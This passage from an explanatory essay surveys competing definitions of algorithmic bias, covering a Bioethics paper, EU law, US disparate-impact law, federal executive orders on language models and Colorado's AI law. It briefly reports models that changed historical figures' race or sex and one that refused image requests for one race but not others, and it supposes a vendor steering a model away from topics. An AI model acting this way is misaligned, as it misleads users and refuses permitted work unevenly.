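The reply works against elaborate models of a fair world, but not against every ideal, since it is just as easy to check whether a bank approves equal shares of men and women. Observed baselines also lose some of this advantage when the records are wrong, as at the prejudiced bank. Someone still has to choose which records to use, such as costs or illness for the hospital algorithm.

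### Must everyone be able to accept a claim of bias?

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025), a paper in the journal Bioethics, proposes a way to handle this disagreement. It argues that officials and campaigners should call an algorithm biased only if nobody could reasonably disagree. The argument has four main steps:

1. To call an algorithm biased is normally to demand that someone improve it, limit its use or compensate the people it harms.
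2. People who press a moral demand through laws, official guidelines or campaigns treat others as equals only if nobody could reasonably reject the demand.
3. The usual definitions of algorithmic bias assume that inequality is unjust and that it is always wrong to contribute to an injustice.
4. People can reasonably reject both assumptions.

On this view, claims of bias that depend on those definitions are attempts to coerce people. The restriction doesn't apply to a philosophy seminar or to a company that decides its own software is too biased to use.

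Two people disagree reasonably only if both reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are morally motivated. The paper argues that some vaccine mandates pass this test, because even libertarians, who put great weight on personal freedom, accept limits on endangering others.

The main example is an algorithm that detects a serious eye disease in people with diabetes. Trained staff find 90 percent of cases. The algorithm finds 97 percent of cases in an ethnic minority and 100 percent in everyone else. Both groups are better off than before, but the minority gains less. An egalitarian would see something wrong with this, while someone who thinks justice requires only that everyone get good enough care would not. Officials therefore shouldn't call the algorithm biased.

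If the algorithm found only 89 percent of the minority's cases, it would serve minority patients worse than doctors already do. There would then be a reason to object under each theory of justice that the paper considers. Even a libertarian could say that doctors who used it would be deceiving patients who expect normal care.

In a more complicated version, the minority makes up at least 20 percent of people with diabetes but only 7.3 percent of those staff refer to a specialist. Workplace discrimination has pushed many of its members into insecure jobs, where they can't afford to take time off for screening. For every 1,000 patients staff would refer without the algorithm, using it raises the number from the minority from 73 to about 79 and the number of other patients from 927 to about 1,030. The minority's share therefore falls to 7.1 percent, even though more of its members get help.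 The paper argues that people can reasonably disagree about whether doctors do anything wrong by using the algorithm, since ending workplace discrimination may not be their job. It compares the doctors' choice to Taylor Swift selling tickets, which might widen unjust inequalities without being wrong.

The resulting definition is that an algorithm is biased against a group if and only if:

- it is less accurate for that group than for others;
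- its use violates distributive justice by even the most permissive reasonable standard; and
- nobody could reasonably deny that its users caused this violation by failing in their responsibilities.

This definition distinguishes between the two banks. Measured against who would actually repay, the prejudiced bank's classifier is correct for 90 percent of men but only 74 percent of women. The paper holds that refusing some applicants while approving others with the same risk is clear bias, so this bank probably meets the definition if it should have checked its labels. The bank whose applicants included underpaid women does not meet it, because its classifier is correct for 90 percent of both groups. The definition therefore covers label bias but not societal bias that accurate predictions reproduce.

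The paper argues that libertarians, though permissive about what the law should allow, can still call some things biased, because libertarianism is a theory of when force is justified, not of everything that is wrong. They can condemn a bank that discriminates and put social pressure on it without wanting the law to intervene. They might even be stricter than egalitarians about the employment agency, because they object to the taxes that fund it and would consider any inequality it creates unjust.

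The women whom the bank refuses complain instead that the least demanding theory wins when reasonable theories conflict, which will often leave things as they are. The bank has power over its applicants too, yet it doesn't have to show that they couldn't reasonably reject its policy. A supporter of this rule could answer that refusing a loan doesn't demand anything of the applicant. But if keeping the status quo is also a moral choice, it isn't obvious why only critics of the status quo should have to meet this standard.

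### What European law asks for

Lawmakers have to choose an ideal before philosophers agree on one. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at both formal equality (treating like cases alike) and substantive equality (giving people genuinely equal opportunities). Because of the substantive aim, they prefer fairness measures that don't simply accept the labels.

The law partly supports this reading. Meding (2025) explains in *It's complicated* that EU law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute, intentionally or not. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. A company can justify such a rule if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means.

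The ban on indirect discrimination supports Wachter and colleagues, because a bank that approves fewer women for loans may have to give a reason. But avoiding defaults looks like a legitimate aim, so the bank might still be able to refuse the underpaid women. Meding adds that the right to non-discrimination is not absolute and that lawmakers must balance it against other rights. Critics of egalitarian definitions of bias raise the deeper objection that the law shouldn't impose substantive equality on people who can reasonably reject it.

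The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The requirement for representative data uses an observed baseline, since such data match the world as it is. The rule on illegal discrimination adopts whatever ideal non-discrimination law contains.

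Meding notes that the Act does not define bias. An earlier definition from the European Commission refers to systematic errors that "create unfair outcomes". This does not settle the hardest case, a classifier that accurately predicts that underpaid women will default, because it may produce an unfair outcome without making a systematic error. Meding also warns of "fairness hacking", in which developers choose whichever measure makes their system look fair.

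Technical standards may narrow the choice, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others for high-risk systems.

The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen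 Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, because they only delay those demands.

### Disparate impact in the United States

The American counterpart to indirect discrimination is called disparate impact. An employer can break the law with a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group, even without meaning to. *Executive Order 14281*, a summary by the law firm Taft, gives the example of requiring a high school diploma when people in some groups are less likely to have one. The Supreme Court first recognized the theory in Griggs v. Duke Power in 1971, and Congress added it to the Civil Rights Act in 1991, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

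Disparate impact law combines an ideal with an observed baseline. Unequal hiring rates raise suspicion of discrimination, much as they would under demographic parity. The employer can then defend its hiring rule by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. A test that screened out women who could do the job would probably fail this standard, but one that accurately identified good workers might survive, even if injustice had left fewer women with the necessary skills.

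In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing these rules, review pending cases that rely on them, and look for legal grounds to challenge similar state laws.

The order defends "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". It argues that employers who fear a lawsuit over unequal results will balance their workforce by race, which is itself discrimination. They may also give up useful skill tests, which hurts both employers and the applicants who would have done well. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the order as restoring the promise of the civil rights movement.

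Defenders of disparate impact can answer that a rule may do the same damage whether or not anyone intended it. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* cites literacy tests, which officials used to keep Black Americans from voting. It argues that if disadvantaging people deliberately is wrong, doing so by accident is also wrong, though those responsible may deserve less blame. Some hiring tests also exclude more of one group without measuring the skills a job requires. Even libertarians could object to these tests, because a company that uses them wastes its shareholders' money.

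The order's baseline is equal treatment under the same rules. This is also an ideal, but for the procedure rather than the results. The standard is hard to apply to classifiers because they have no intentions. Suppose the prejudiced bank removes sex from its data and the classifier infers it from other features. The bank may not have meant to refuse creditworthy women, and women's lower approval rate may be the only visible sign that something is wrong.

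An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress. L&E Global's *USA* (2025) points out that the order's goal of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" is more limited than it may sound. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law, so workers can sue on their own whatever the agencies' priorities are.

### Federal rules for truthful and neutral models

In July 2025, a second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), set out two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to give truthful answers to factual questions, prioritize historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

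The order's examples include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, and one that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced such images for other races. Supporters can say that a government shouldn't pay for a tool that gives false information, whatever the motive.

The historical examples rest on a strong observed baseline, because there are facts about who the Founding Fathers were. The complaint about images of achievement rests on the ideal that a model should treat requests about different races alike. Neither principle settles how many women should appear in pictures of engineers, since someone who asks for an engineer may not be asking a factual question. A developer who secretly added "female" to half of these requests might violate the neutrality principle, but disclosing the practice could be enough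 to comply.

A critic can object that the order itself isn't neutral. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that belong to it. But whether discrimination explains a particular gap is partly a factual question. A truthful answer about the hospital algorithm would have to mention that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A company that wanted to keep its federal contracts might make its model avoid the subject.

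The Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). New contracts for language models must require compliance with both principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply basic documents and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may ask for more, including a model's hidden instructions and the results of the vendor's own bias tests.

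The guidance sets no passing score for those tests. It suggests testing pairs of prompts on political topics, which is usually a check on whether a model treats opposing sides alike. This ideal of equal treatment can conflict with truth-seeking when one side's claim has better evidence. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the guidance as in force until December 11, 2027, unless the office extends it.

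### Colorado and the dispute over truthful outputs

A third order, signed in December 2025, applies the idea of truthfulness to state laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, the order also calls for a list of state laws that require ideological bias or make models alter truthful outputs, and restricts some federal funding for states that don't comply with a proposed national framework. Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential executive order on a national artificial intelligence policy framework* lists the order as in force.

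The order's main example was a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". The order said the law might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. This is a reasonable worry about predictions. If 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women would repay a loan, a law that required equal predictions for both groups would make some of the predictions false.

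The worry applies less clearly to decisions. Refusing a loan is neither true nor false, and a bank can change whom it approves without changing its predictions. Whether an output is truthful also depends on what the label is supposed to record. The hospital algorithm's scores were truthful about costs but not about patients' health. A rule that protects truthful outputs therefore uses observed data as the baseline without specifying which observations count.

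Colorado's 2024 law tried to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination by placing duties on developers and others (PYMNTS, *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation*, 2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it in April 2026. On May 14, the state repealed and replaced the law before it had taken effect (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the new law as narrower and gives January 1, 2027 as the compliance date. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the lawsuit had led to a suspension of enforcement, but the state kept the January date in its October draft rules.

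One of the new law's main requirements is meaningful human review of automated decisions. A woman refused by a bank's software could use such a review to challenge the decision, and the state would not have to define a fair approval rate. But the reviewer still needs a standard. If the bank tells its reviewers to check only whether the software followed the records, they will repeat any injustice those records contain.

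The argument in Colorado is now mostly about how much to require of companies. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw objects that parts of the draft go beyond the law and are unworkable, and that the state hasn't estimated what they would cost. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer and children's organizations in asking the state for stronger rules.
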